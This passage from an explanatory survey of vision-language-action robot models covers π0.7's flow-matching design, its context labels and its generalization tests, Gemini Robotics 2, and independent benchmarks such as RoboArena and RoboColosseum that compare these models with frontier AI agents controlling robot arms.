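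3. A smaller network called the action expert, with 860 million parameters, uses the vision-language model's internal representations to produce a chunk of 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second.
4. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the commands, then switches to a new chunk based on fresh images. The model computes the new chunk while the robot is still moving. During training, the team simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the movement would stay smooth.

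The action expert produces each chunk by flow matching, a method that starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a plausible movement. A simpler network could predict the commands directly, but it would have trouble when people had done the same thing in different ways, because it would tend to average their movements. If the arm passes a cup on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, the average path hits the cup.

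Suppose a joint turns by 10 degrees in a recording. During training, the algorithm draws a random number, say −6, and picks a point on the line between −6 and 10, such as the halfway point, 2. The network receives the 2, the fraction of the way from −6 to 10 (here one half), and the robot's observations. It has to predict the recorded value minus the random one, which is 10 − (−6) = 16. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction over many recordings, random numbers and points on the line.

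When the robot is running, there is no recorded value to use as a target. The action expert starts from a fresh random number and moves to a final value in five equal steps, predicting the direction at each step. It does this for all 50 commands and all the joints together, so the commands fit one another. Depending on the random start, the resulting movement may pass the cup on the left or on the right.

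Ai and colleagues write the training objective as

maximize the average over the training data of log π(a | o, C)

where π is the policy, a is a recorded chunk of actions, o is what the robot had recently observed, and C is the context, meaning everything in the prompt. Training adjusts the weights so that the recorded movements become as probable as possible, given the observations and the context. The exact probability is hard to calculate, so flow matching optimizes an approximation to it.

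This is behaviour cloning, and the formula has no term for success. A policy trained this way on clumsy recordings will learn to be clumsy, unless the context lets it distinguish clumsy recordings from good ones. Most of what is new in π0.7 concerns the context, C.

The vision-language model and the action expert also learn from different signals. The vision-language model learns to predict movements as a series of discrete symbols, much as it predicts words, which is a comparatively stable way to train. The action expert takes the vision-language model's internal state as input, but the action expert's errors do not change the vision-language model's weights.

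### From RT-2 to π0.5

In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a vision-language model trained to output a robot arm's movements in the same form as words, so that knowledge from the web could help it handle objects and instructions missing from the robot data. That same year, a large group of laboratories pooled recordings from 22 robots in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment. An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its joints, hands and sensors. Pooling makes sense only if recordings from one body are useful for training a robot with a different one.

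Physical Intelligence followed in 2024 with π0, which combined a pretrained vision-language model with flow matching. The company called it a first step toward "artificial physical intelligence" and said that folding a shirt is a much harder engineering problem than winning at chess. A 2025 successor, π0.5, was designed to work in homes that were not in its training data.

These models received only a short description of the task as context. Ai and colleagues write that VLAs before π0.7 could not do new tasks, and often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless someone fine-tuned them for the task.

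### Labelling good and bad recordings

Robotics teams often train only on carefully chosen demonstrations, which wastes a lot of data. Physical Intelligence also used failed demonstrations, recordings of its older models at work, first-person videos filmed by people, and images and text from the web. The team added labels to the context to keep the model from imitating the failures.

| Part of the context | In training | On the robot |
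|---|---|---|
| Current step | A description such as "open the fridge door" | Comes from a person or a second model |
| Goal images | Camera views from later in the recording, or generated ones | Generated by an image model |
| Speed | Length of the recording | A length shorter than about 85% of recordings of the task |
| Quality | A person's rating from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made an error in this segment | Always "false" |
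| Control mode | Commands for the joints or for the position of the hand | Whichever suits the task |

The model learns what both poor and excellent work look like, and at test time the team prompts it for excellent work. The team can also strengthen the effect by computing the movement with and without the quality labels, then shifting the result further in the direction the labels changed it. During training, the team randomly left out most parts of the context so that the model could work without them.

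The goal images come from a separate 14-billion-parameter model, adapted from an open image generator called BAGEL. It receives the current camera views and the current step, and generates images of how the scene should look after that step. The action expert then has the easier task of finding a movement that leads from the current view to the goal image. Some of π0.7's generality therefore comes from this second, larger model, which has learned from far more kinds of scene than any robot has visited. Generating the images takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre graphics processors, and the system renews them at least every four seconds.

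The researchers tested the labels using recordings of people operating robots to fold T-shirts and shorts. They sorted the recordings by speed and quality, then trained eight models from scratch, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them. The models with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. Without labels, adding poorer recordings could make a model worse. The comparison is well controlled but covers only one task.

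The labels also let π0.7 learn from specialist models. Physical Intelligence had previously used reinforcement learning to train separate models to make espresso, build cardboard boxes and fold laundry. π0.7 matched their success rates and completed more items per hour on the boxes and the hardest laundry. When the team left out either the labels from the context or the recordings of older models from the training data, performance fell on all these tasks, especially in items per hour.

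Combining several specialists' skills in one model is useful, but π0.7 trained on recordings of the specialists, so someone had to train those specialists first. The result is good evidence that one model can hold many skills, but other tests are needed to show whether those skills carry over to anything new.

### Unfamiliar rooms and unfamiliar wording

Developers' own tests suggest that VLAs cope well with changes in appearance and less well with changes in movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports an average progress score of 0.83 in familiar conditions and 0.81 when the scene looked different. The score was 0.76 with altered instructions, 0.70 with new tasks, and 0.54 with changes to the required movement. These scores include partial credit for unfinished attempts, so they are not completion rates.

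The gap between appearance and movement is consistent with the trials by Gao and colleagues. Perhaps surprisingly, scores were higher on new tasks than on changed movements. A new task can consist entirely of familiar movements, whereas a familiar task may need a reach or grip the robot has never made.

π0.7's test in new rooms took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. Ai and colleagues set 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions, such as tidying items, using furniture or cleaning up a spill. The rooms were deliberately messy, so the robot could have done many other things and had to rely on the instruction. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6.

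The share of instructions followed tends to be higher than the share of scenarios completed, because occasional failures add up over a sequence of instructions, as they did for the Rubik's cube hand.

The researchers also varied the wording of the instructions. All three of the company's models could follow plain ones such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did better than its predecessors on indirect ones, such as requests for the object a person would use to eat soup or for the fruit on the largest plate, and it did better still when given generated goal images.

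In two other tests, the instructions contradicted what the robot had seen in training. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the opposite, with seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of rubbish. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings only showed food going the other way. A policy that ignores the instructions can do well in training, because the scene alone predicts what happens next, but it would fail these tests.

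π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both. In the microwave test it needed the goal images, so language alone was apparently too weak to overcome the habit. These results are fairly strong evidence that π0.7 uses its instructions. They are weaker evidence of new physical skill, since opening doors and lifting plates were familiar actions.

### New tasks and the air fryer

Most attention went to tasks for which the company had collected no recordings. In some short ones, π0.7 pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped a pair of headphones with a cloth and made a desk fan spin, without further training. Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% on familiar tasks.

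Longer tasks did not work this way. The best-known example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts when given just the overall instruction, then completed only part of the task.

The researchers then tried coaching, in which a person watched the robot and gave one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer" or "pick up the sweet potato". With this help π0.7 performed the task much more effectively. It also did better than earlier models when coached to empty an air fryer and to toast a bagel, which involves opening a toaster oven, turning its knob and fetching a plate from a cupboard. Goal images improved the results further. The earlier models mostly could not follow the instructions closely enough for coaching to help.

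In a coached trial, the person works out the steps and the robot carries them out, much as the cube hand carried out a solver's moves. But the system can also learn from coaching. The team used transcripts of coached sessions to fine-tune a second model that looks at the scene and issues the next instruction. On five new tasks, the combined system performed about as well on its own as it had with a human coach, and nobody had to steer the arms to record demonstrations.

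Teaching a robot a new job this way takes little effort, but the robot needs new coached sessions for each unfamiliar job. An agent that could do almost any task would have to work out the steps itself, and the unaided air-fryer attempt is the best evidence of how well π0.7 can do that.

### The dispute over similar training episodes

Physical Intelligence presented the air fryer test as an early sign of compositional generalization, in which a system does a new task by combining skills it learned separately. This claim depends on what was in the training data. After a long search, the company found two of its own recordings in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus some relevant material in DROID, a public collection of recordings made with the Franka robot arm. It judged all of these "quite different" from what its mobile robot did in the tests.

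The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees. In the DROID video that the company published, the Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside. With a sweet potato in place of the bottle, this would be most of the task. The company's own two recordings show the remaining part, closing the fryer. The Decoder compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where test questions appeared in the training text, so a correct answer may be recall.

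Ai and colleagues anticipated this objection. They concede that with such a large dataset it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new, because related skills may appear under another label or within another task. π0.7 may well be "remixing" behaviour from elsewhere. But they argue that compositional generalization consists of such remixing, and that the result is much the same for a user, who can ask for the task instead of collecting data for it.

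The reply is partly convincing. π0.7 could not have succeeded by replaying the DROID recording, because its arms, cameras and surroundings were different and the recorded commands would have moved it to the wrong places. Simple recall also does not fit well with the failed unaided attempt, since a model that had stored the whole task should not have needed a person to name the steps. But the DROID recording already combines opening the drawer with putting something in it, so the company cannot claim that π0.7 was the first to join those two skills.

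The distinction seems to matter in practice. Although it makes no difference to somebody who owns an air fryer, it matters a great deal for predicting what will happen with the next appliance. If π0.7 needs a close match in its training data, it will fail with a machine that no robot has ever been recorded using, and each new kind of appliance will need at least a few recordings. If it can combine widely separated skills, it may need no recordings of the new appliance. Chollet's measure of generalization difficulty addresses the same question.

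A direct test would be to remove every air-fryer recording, retrain the model and repeat the coached trials. Ai and colleagues ran a broader version of this experiment on some of the short unfamiliar tasks. They trained one model without the 20% of robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The model trained without the varied data did substantially worse than the other.

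This is good evidence that variety matters in its own right, as the Adaptive Agents Team also found in simulated worlds. It does not settle the dispute, because the most varied fifth of the data is also the most likely to contain recordings resembling the test tasks. The model may have performed worse because it lost variety in general or because it lost a few close matches.

### Folding shirts with a heavier robot

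Ai and colleagues also tested whether a robot could do a task that only other robots had demonstrated. They used four rearrangement tasks and varied how much the robots differed.

| Task | Robots that supplied the recordings | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several kinds | Small two-armed robot | All three models did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | Large two-armed robot | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did badly, π0.6 and π0.7 well |
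| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | Large one-armed robot | π0.7 clearly ahead of both predecessors |

The large robots used the UR5e, an industrial arm that is longer and much heavier than those on the company's usual robots. π0.7's advantage was clearest where the robots' bodies differed most. The three models also differed in their training data and design, so the table shows progress from one version to the next but not what caused it.

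The main result came from a harder task, in which π0.7 had to fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms. All the recordings of laundry folding came from other machines, mostly the small two-armed robot. Folding needs several precise grips in a row, and a heavy arm is poorly suited to them. With generated goal images, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of trials. Each trial began with the shirt flat on the table, and success required full marks for three folds and for neatness.

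For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced remote-control operators. They had 375 hours of practice on average, but none had folded a shirt with this robot. Each had three attempts and no warm-up. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. On average, they completed 90.9% of the task, compared with 85.6% for π0.7.

The comparison is sensible because both the operators and the model knew the task from a different machine. But "matches human experts" would be a misleading summary, because the operators were controlling an unfamiliar, heavy robot. With their own hands, they would presumably have folded nearly every shirt. They would also have improved with practice, and the study measured only their first three attempts.

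The numbers are less precise than they look. Thirty trials cannot produce 80.6%, since 24 successes make 80% and 25 make 83.3%, so there is a small error or an unexplained detail in the scoring. Twenty-four successes in 30 trials would be compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%. Ai and colleagues do not state how many trials the robot's 80% is based on.

π0.7 also changed its technique. On the small robot, operators tilted the gripper and pressed the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arm better. A policy that merely copied the recorded motion would not have done this. Ai and colleagues give the grocery bag as a second example, because the small robot held the bag open with one arm and the large one simply dropped the shirts in. That case is less telling, since the large robot had only one arm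 to use.

π0.7's training data included the two-armed UR5e, though Physical Intelligence describes it as one of the least represented robots. The recordings of the backpack and the food containers came from it. The data also showed shirts being folded, but never by this robot. The experiment is therefore a clean test of whether the model can combine two kinds of experience. It is arguably cleaner than the air fryer test, because a company can be fairly sure whether it ever recorded laundry on a particular machine. The experiment does not test how the model performs on a robot it has never controlled.

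### Adapting to a new robot with a little data

Google DeepMind tested models on unfamiliar robots more directly. In July 2026 it released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of three models whose results press coverage tended to merge. The main model is a VLA that can control a whole humanoid robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a reasoning model that plans the steps of a long task and checks whether they worked. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer.

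Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that the small model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. She does not specify whether those examples cover one task or several. This adaptation is fine-tuning, whereas the shirt-folding test was zero-shot.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports results for two robots that appeared in the model's training only during this final stage. The researchers increased the average hours of data per task and compared the model with its predecessor.

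| Robot | Model | Success with least data | Success with most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | On-Device 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The new model performs much better than the older one. Something in its design or earlier training made the same kind of data much more useful. There is no baseline trained from scratch, so the figures do not measure how much experience with other robots helped.

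With the least data, the new model succeeded on only 6.7% of attempts with one robot and 24.4% with the other, so most of the final performance depended on recordings from the new machine. Google DeepMind says the model generalizes poorly to tasks unlike those in its training and has difficulty controlling robots with many joints. A factory could therefore use it to move a known job to a new arm with a day or so of data collection, which would be a real saving, but doing an unfamiliar job is a different ability.

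On-Device 2 and π0.7 thus provide evidence about separate problems. On-Device 2 learned to control new robots from recordings made on them. π0.7 did a task without any recordings of that task on that robot, but it had controlled the robot before. A general-purpose agent would have to learn to control a new robot and also do tasks that were never recorded on it, and neither experiment attempted this combination.

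### What the humanoid could and could not do

In Google DeepMind's demonstration of the main model, a humanoid called Apollo 2 receives a spoken instruction about a watering can, then walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to a set of shelves and puts it in a green bin at the bottom. Parada says this is the first time one of the company's models has controlled an entire humanoid, since earlier versions moved only the upper body.

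The company's charts give a less flattering picture than the video. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists these figures, all of them the developer's own:

| Task | Hardware | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up from a shelf | Apollo, Inspire hands | 76.3% |
| Picking up from a table | Apollo, Inspire hands | 68.4% |
| Picking up from the floor | Apollo, Inspire hands | 45.7% |
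| Unscrewing a light bulb | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 32% |
| General picking and placing | Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | 74.2% |

The robot failed more often than it succeeded at picking things up from the floor. It has to crouch and keep its balance while it reaches, so an error in the legs can ruin an otherwise good grip. Reaching a shelf or a table requires less control of the legs.

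The robot succeeded 92% of the time at removing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at inserting one, although both tasks use the same object and hand, and nearly the same motion in opposite directions. A bulb that is already in its socket stays in line while the fingers turn it. To insert one, the hand has to line up the thread first, and a small error there makes the turning useless. People hardly notice this difference, so someone who saw a video of the robot removing a bulb would probably assume that it could also insert one.

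All five figures for the SharpaWave hand are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 trials per task. If there were 25, the true rate for screwing in a bulb could be between about 20% and 55%, but the gap between the two bulb tasks would still be far too large to be due to chance.

The SharpaWave hand has 22 degrees of freedom, nearly as many as the hand that turned the Rubik's cube. The earlier hand had only one skill, whereas the humanoid attempts many jobs when instructed in ordinary sentences, though it does several of them unreliably. Robots can attempt a much wider range of tasks than in 2019. The figures do not show that finger control has improved as much, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

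Planning has changed more clearly. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can break many kinds of request into steps, not just solving a scrambled cube, and try again when a step fails. It still relies on the VLA to carry out each step, so a correct plan for replacing a light bulb is of limited use when the robot hand completes the last step about a third of the time.

The robots are also slow. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that they pause before movements that people make without thinking. Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal and said that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity" for a successor released since then, but gives no success rates.

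## Independent trials of robot models in everyday places

Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind ran most of the published tests of their robot models themselves. A developer that tests its own robot chooses the tasks, the rooms and the number of attempts, and even an honest developer will tend to pick tasks it thinks the robot can do. Outside evaluators can test the robot in places its developer has never been, on tasks nobody prepared for.

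Public tests in simulation solve part of this problem by giving every laboratory the same tasks, but the tasks are fixed, so laboratories can train for them. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports that a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, succeeded in 381 of 400 attempts (95.2%). Jiang, Tan and colleagues argue in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) that such a score measures success under one fixed setup, though researchers routinely treat it as evidence of general ability. To check LIBERO for shortcuts, they used a small model with about 90 million parameters and no language encoder, so it could not read the instructions. If such a model can score well, a high score is not evidence that a policy understands instructions.

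### Blind comparisons at seven universities

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead lets evaluators invent the tasks. A central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains why.

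Evaluators at seven universities made 612 of these paired comparisons among seven policies, all on the same type of robot arm, the Franka. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from paired comparisons matched the ranking from all the attempts more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. For general-purpose policies, varied tasks apparently matter more than strictly controlled conditions. Unlike the tests by Gao and colleagues, however, these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a single change, such as a shifted camera.

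The strongest policy, π0-FAST-DROID, builds on work that three of RoboArena's researchers co-wrote, which is a good reason to hide policy names from evaluators. Hiding them doesn't prevent every kind of bias, however, and Atreya and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied what dishonest evaluators could do.

A year later, in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, Pertsch (2026) reported signs of manipulation and announced changes to the procedures. Teams earn evaluations of their own policies by volunteering to test other people's. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. This could distort the ranking if a team dropped comparisons that were going badly for its own policy.

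### RoboColosseum's open trials

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project that used paid staff instead of volunteers. The trials ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026 in offices, libraries, parks, dormitories, homes, food courts and factories across Singapore, Malaysia and China. Up to 30 full-time operators ran the robots.

The project used four kinds of robot: the SO-101, a cheap single arm; the Franka, a research-grade arm; the two-armed YAM; and the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. It tested five VLAs, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. It also tested three frontier agents (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7), which are leading general AI models that were not built for robotics and operate a robot through a software interface.

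In the open trials, an evaluator made up a task from whatever objects were at hand, and two unnamed models attempted it in turn on the same robot. The trials included 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, each with a different task. The VLAs had trained on a large collection of recordings from the same kind of robot, but neither they nor the agents received training for the task.

Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling soft objects. No system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category. Among the VLAs, MolmoAct2 from the Allen Institute for AI did best in all six, with success rates from 6% to 13%.

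Each evaluator also rated the task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The models together completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, but 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6% to 3.5%, so on the hardest tasks the robots usually failed near the beginning. Evaluators seem to have recorded the difficulty along with the results, and a task may look harder after two robots have failed at it, which could exaggerate the decline. It would not affect the 13% ceiling, which doesn't depend on the ratings.

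These success rates are far below the 60% to 80% that Physical Intelligence reported for π0.7 on unfamiliar tasks. Part of the difference may be because π0.7, which was not in the trials, is a better model than those tested, and part is probably due to who chose the tasks.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Because every comparison used a different task, a plain success rate would depend partly on which tasks a model happened to get. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, using a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model:

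P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. As the gap grows in either direction, the probability approaches 100% or 0%. For the public ranking, the team converts ability to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players:

rating = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × ability

If a model is 200 points above a task's difficulty on this scale, the gap in the original units is 200 × ln 10 / 400, or about 1.15. The formula then gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.15)), or about 76%. This is the same as the expected score of a chess player rated 200 points above an opponent, with the task as the opponent.

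A 200-point lead over another model means about 3.2 times the odds of success. If the weaker model completes a task 3% of the time, the stronger one completes it about 9% of the time. A model can therefore rank well above another and still fail most of the time.

Two attempts at a task are little evidence of how hard it is, though the task was probably easy if both models succeed and probably hard if both fail. The evaluator's rating from 1 to 10 gives an initial estimate of the difficulty, which the outcomes can then shift.

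The team tested the ranking by repeatedly splitting the sites into two random groups and ranking the models separately in each. For the Franka and the two-armed robot, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs of models. For the SO-101, the cheapest arm, they agreed on only 59%, where chance would give 50%, so the ranking on that arm is not very reliable. Across the whole dataset, random samples needed about 1,100 comparisons to match the final ranking on 90% of pairs, and nearly 4,800 to match it on 95%. A company video with a handful of attempts is therefore too little evidence to compare one robot model with another.

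### A hundred training demonstrations per task

RoboColosseum's other set of trials measured how well the VLAs learned particular tasks, five for each robot. Operators recorded 100 training demonstrations of each task by steering the robot themselves, and the team fine-tuned every VLA on the same recordings. Each model then had 25 trials. The table gives the average success rates.

| Model | SO-101 | Franka | Two-armed YAM | G1 humanoid |
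|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

π0.5 did remarkably well on the two-armed robot. It swept up tissues with a brush and dustpan, took a bowl out of a microwave and cleared a table without a single failure in 75 trials. These results and the 13% ceiling in the open trials are compatible. The operators recorded the training demonstrations at the test site, on the same robot and in the same surroundings, so the model had to learn one job in one place. Someone willing to record a hundred demonstrations in their own kitchen might get a useful robot out of it, at least for that job.

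The models learned some tasks much better than others, which their average scores don't show. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 placed the marker in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer far enough. Many failures came near the end of a task. When asked to close a laptop, MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 trials but closed it completely in only seven.

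Operators also stopped two tests for safety, one after a single trial, and the team counted the remaining trials as failures. This lowers two of the YAM's averages, but it seems fair because people would stop using a robot that might break the microwave.

Giving every model the same recordings comes close to Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. But the trials have no baseline trained from scratch, so they do not measure how much pretraining helped.

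The results also depend on how well outsiders can train a model. In one early attempt, the team's settings caused GR00T to predict the same movement regardless of its camera input. The team noticed and changed the settings, but a less obvious mistake could go unnoticed and make a good model look bad. Developers are less likely to have this problem with their own models.

### No completed tasks on the humanoid

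The G1 attempted its five tasks in real homes in Malaysia: putting a plate in a dish rack, carrying a box to a table, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging keys on a hook. Each model made 125 attempts in total, and none completed a task. This result is still consistent with a true average success rate of up to about 3% for each model.

Average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Walking forward is the first item on the progress checklist for four of the tasks, so a low score may mean the robot did little more than approach the table. The most promising result was π0.5's average of 44% progress on the washing machine.

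Google DeepMind's own figures for its model on the Apollo humanoid, such as 76.3% for picking things up from a shelf, look very different. They come from shorter tasks, a different robot and a newer model. It is unclear from the two sets of figures which of these differences mattered most, but the comparison suggests that success at picking up an object is a poor predictor of success at a chore that also requires the robot to walk, turn and put the object away.

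### Rankings that change with the robot

If some VLAs were simply more capable than others, they should rank in roughly the same order on every robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they disagree as much as possible overall. For the four robots in the fine-tuning trials, W was 0.24. With four rankings, this means the average correlation between any two of them was about zero. GR00T, for example, came first on the SO-101 and fourth on the Franka and the YAM.

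Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, because its ranking reflects only how far each model got before failing. Without the humanoid, W rises to about 0.5, which is moderate agreement. Each robot also had its own tasks, so the differences are not all due to the robots' bodies.

The models' ranking also changed between the open trials and the fine-tuning trials. On the Franka, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs in the open trials and first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second to last. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.4 on the Franka, −0.2 on the SO-101 and 0.2 on the YAM. Correlations from five models are very imprecise, and the two sets of trials used different tasks and differently trained versions of the models. Still, the results don't support the common assumption that the models that do well without task-specific training also learn new tasks fastest.

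### How a general AI model moves an arm

The frontier agents took part in the open trials on every robot except the humanoid. Unlike a VLA, which produces a continuous stream of movement commands, an agent works in turns:

1. The agent receives the current camera images, the robot's joint positions as a list of numbers, and the instruction. A fixed text describes the robot, its workspace and its cameras, and includes general advice on how to approach an object with the gripper.
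2. It replies with a target position for every joint and a sentence or two explaining the move. Alternatively, it can declare the task done or give up.
3. The software checks the target against safety limits, works out a smooth path to it and moves the arm.
4. The agent receives new images and chooses its next move. It can make up to 30 such decisions in a trial.

The evaluator decides whether the agent has succeeded, even if the agent claims to have finished. The agents were not fine-tuned for the trials and saw no demonstrations.

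In 901 comparisons, a frontier agent and a VLA attempted the same task. The agent made more progress in 394, the VLA in 265, and they tied in 242. The agents led by an average of 5.3 percentage points of progress, but results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led their VLA opponents by 12.1 and 11.0 points, while Grok 4.7 trailed its opponents by 7.5. Astra had the highest estimated overall rating on the Franka arm, and Opus had the highest on the other two arms.

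It is surprising that a general AI model can do this at all. To reach for a mug, it has to work out from a few pictures which joint angles will put the gripper around the handle. By comparison, OpenAI's cube policy needed thousands of years of simulated practice to control one hand. A new robot body is the last step on the ladder of transfer, and the same models operated three different robots after reading a description of each. This is evidence of breadth, but it is less clear how much of the ability came from general knowledge, because outsiders do not know how much robot data the companies trained these models on.

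Despite their lead in progress, the agents were also still far from being able to do the tasks, and had the same 13% ceiling as the VLAs. They were slow because every decision required a reply from a remote server, but the trials limited the number of robot steps rather than the total time, so long pauses did not count against them. The pauses may also have weakened the blinding, because an evaluator could probably guess that an arm that paused after every move was controlled by a frontier agent.

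Other evaluations from October and November 2026 give similarly mixed results. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent ranked first on short tasks, with 73.2% success. It also carried out a new instruction that combined several steps, which neither robot policy in the comparison managed. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that Astra completed 76 of 182 manipulation tasks, or 42%. On tasks that required sitting down, Astra found the target six times and, in five of these, came within 20 centimetres and performed a sitting action, but it never succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon did the same in seven of eight cases, also without success. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) likewise treats frontier agents as a promising route to general robot policies and physical execution as their remaining bottleneck.

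The software between the model and the robot has a large effect too. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested Astra on 20 simulated tasks. The success rate was 20% when the model gave direct joint commands and 40% when it wrote out a separate action for each of several frames. RoboColosseum's agents also had to specify joint positions, so a better interface might have improved their results. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), which used a different benchmark called RoboColiseum, also found that a well-designed interface helped, but that high costs and long waits still limited practical use.

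### Which models and tasks were missing

RoboColosseum tested VLAs that outsiders could download and run, but not the newest closed models, such as π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2. "Frontier agents rival specialized robot models" is therefore a fair summary only for the specialized models in the trials. π0.5's age may matter less than one would expect. According to the essay on leaderboards, the model has stayed near the top for longer than language models usually do, probably because Physical Intelligence trained it on tens of thousands of hours of good robot data.

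The evaluators were supposed to choose feasible tasks, but Nguyen and colleagues report no trials in which a person controlled the same robot to do them. Some of the hardest tasks may have been beyond the hardware, however good the model. Such trials would have shown whether a task failed because of the model or because the gripper could not hold the object. About 30 hired operators also came up with the tasks themselves, and their choices may differ from what a household would want.

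Five of RoboColosseum's authors also worked on MolmoAct2, the VLA that did best in the open trials. Recordings from the MolmoAct2 project supplied the training data for two of the three arms, and the two-armed robot's setup was copied from that project. Blind scoring cannot remove this kind of advantage, although every VLA could use the same data. In the fine-tuning trials, MolmoAct2 came first on a few individual tasks but did not have the best average on any robot. Nobody has yet repeated RoboColosseum's trials, and the paper is a preprint, whereas Atreya and colleagues published RoboArena at a peer-reviewed conference.

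### Household tasks and changed conditions

Independent tests of whole household jobs are rarer, mainly because of the cost. In a contest at Meta that the leaderboard essay's author helped run, a robot had to fetch any object and put it anywhere in a home. Roughly 60 teams entered the simulated version, and the organizers tried three entries in a real apartment. The same entry won in simulation and in the apartment, using conventional planning and a learned model only for recognizing objects.

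When few robots finish a job, organizers often rank them by partial credit. The 2025 household contest on BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* uses the share of a task's sub-goals that a policy achieves, which separates policies even when none finishes the task. But partial credit can make a robot sound more useful than it is, since partial progress has some value when clearing a table but none when closing a fridge. On *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, a policy called DreamZero has a progress score of 34 out of 100 but a success rate of under 5%.

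*X2Real* also shows how much performance depends on familiar conditions. The developer's own model fell from 53.9% success to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in its training. The test is not fully independent, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a drop in its own model's performance. *ManipScope* (2026) found the same pattern across twelve policies on three levels of tasks. The best success rate was 67% on the first level, 44% on the second and 26% on the third, with a different policy leading each time. The policy DM0.5 fell from 58% on the first level to 7% on the third.

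NVIDIA maintains RoboLab, a leaderboard of robot models tested in simulation, and states that its ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. π0-FAST, the type of model that won the 2025 RoboArena comparison, now ranks 18th on RoboLab, with success rates between 6% and 23% on three groups of tasks. So newer models have overtaken it, at least on simulated tasks that mostly involve picking up and placing objects.

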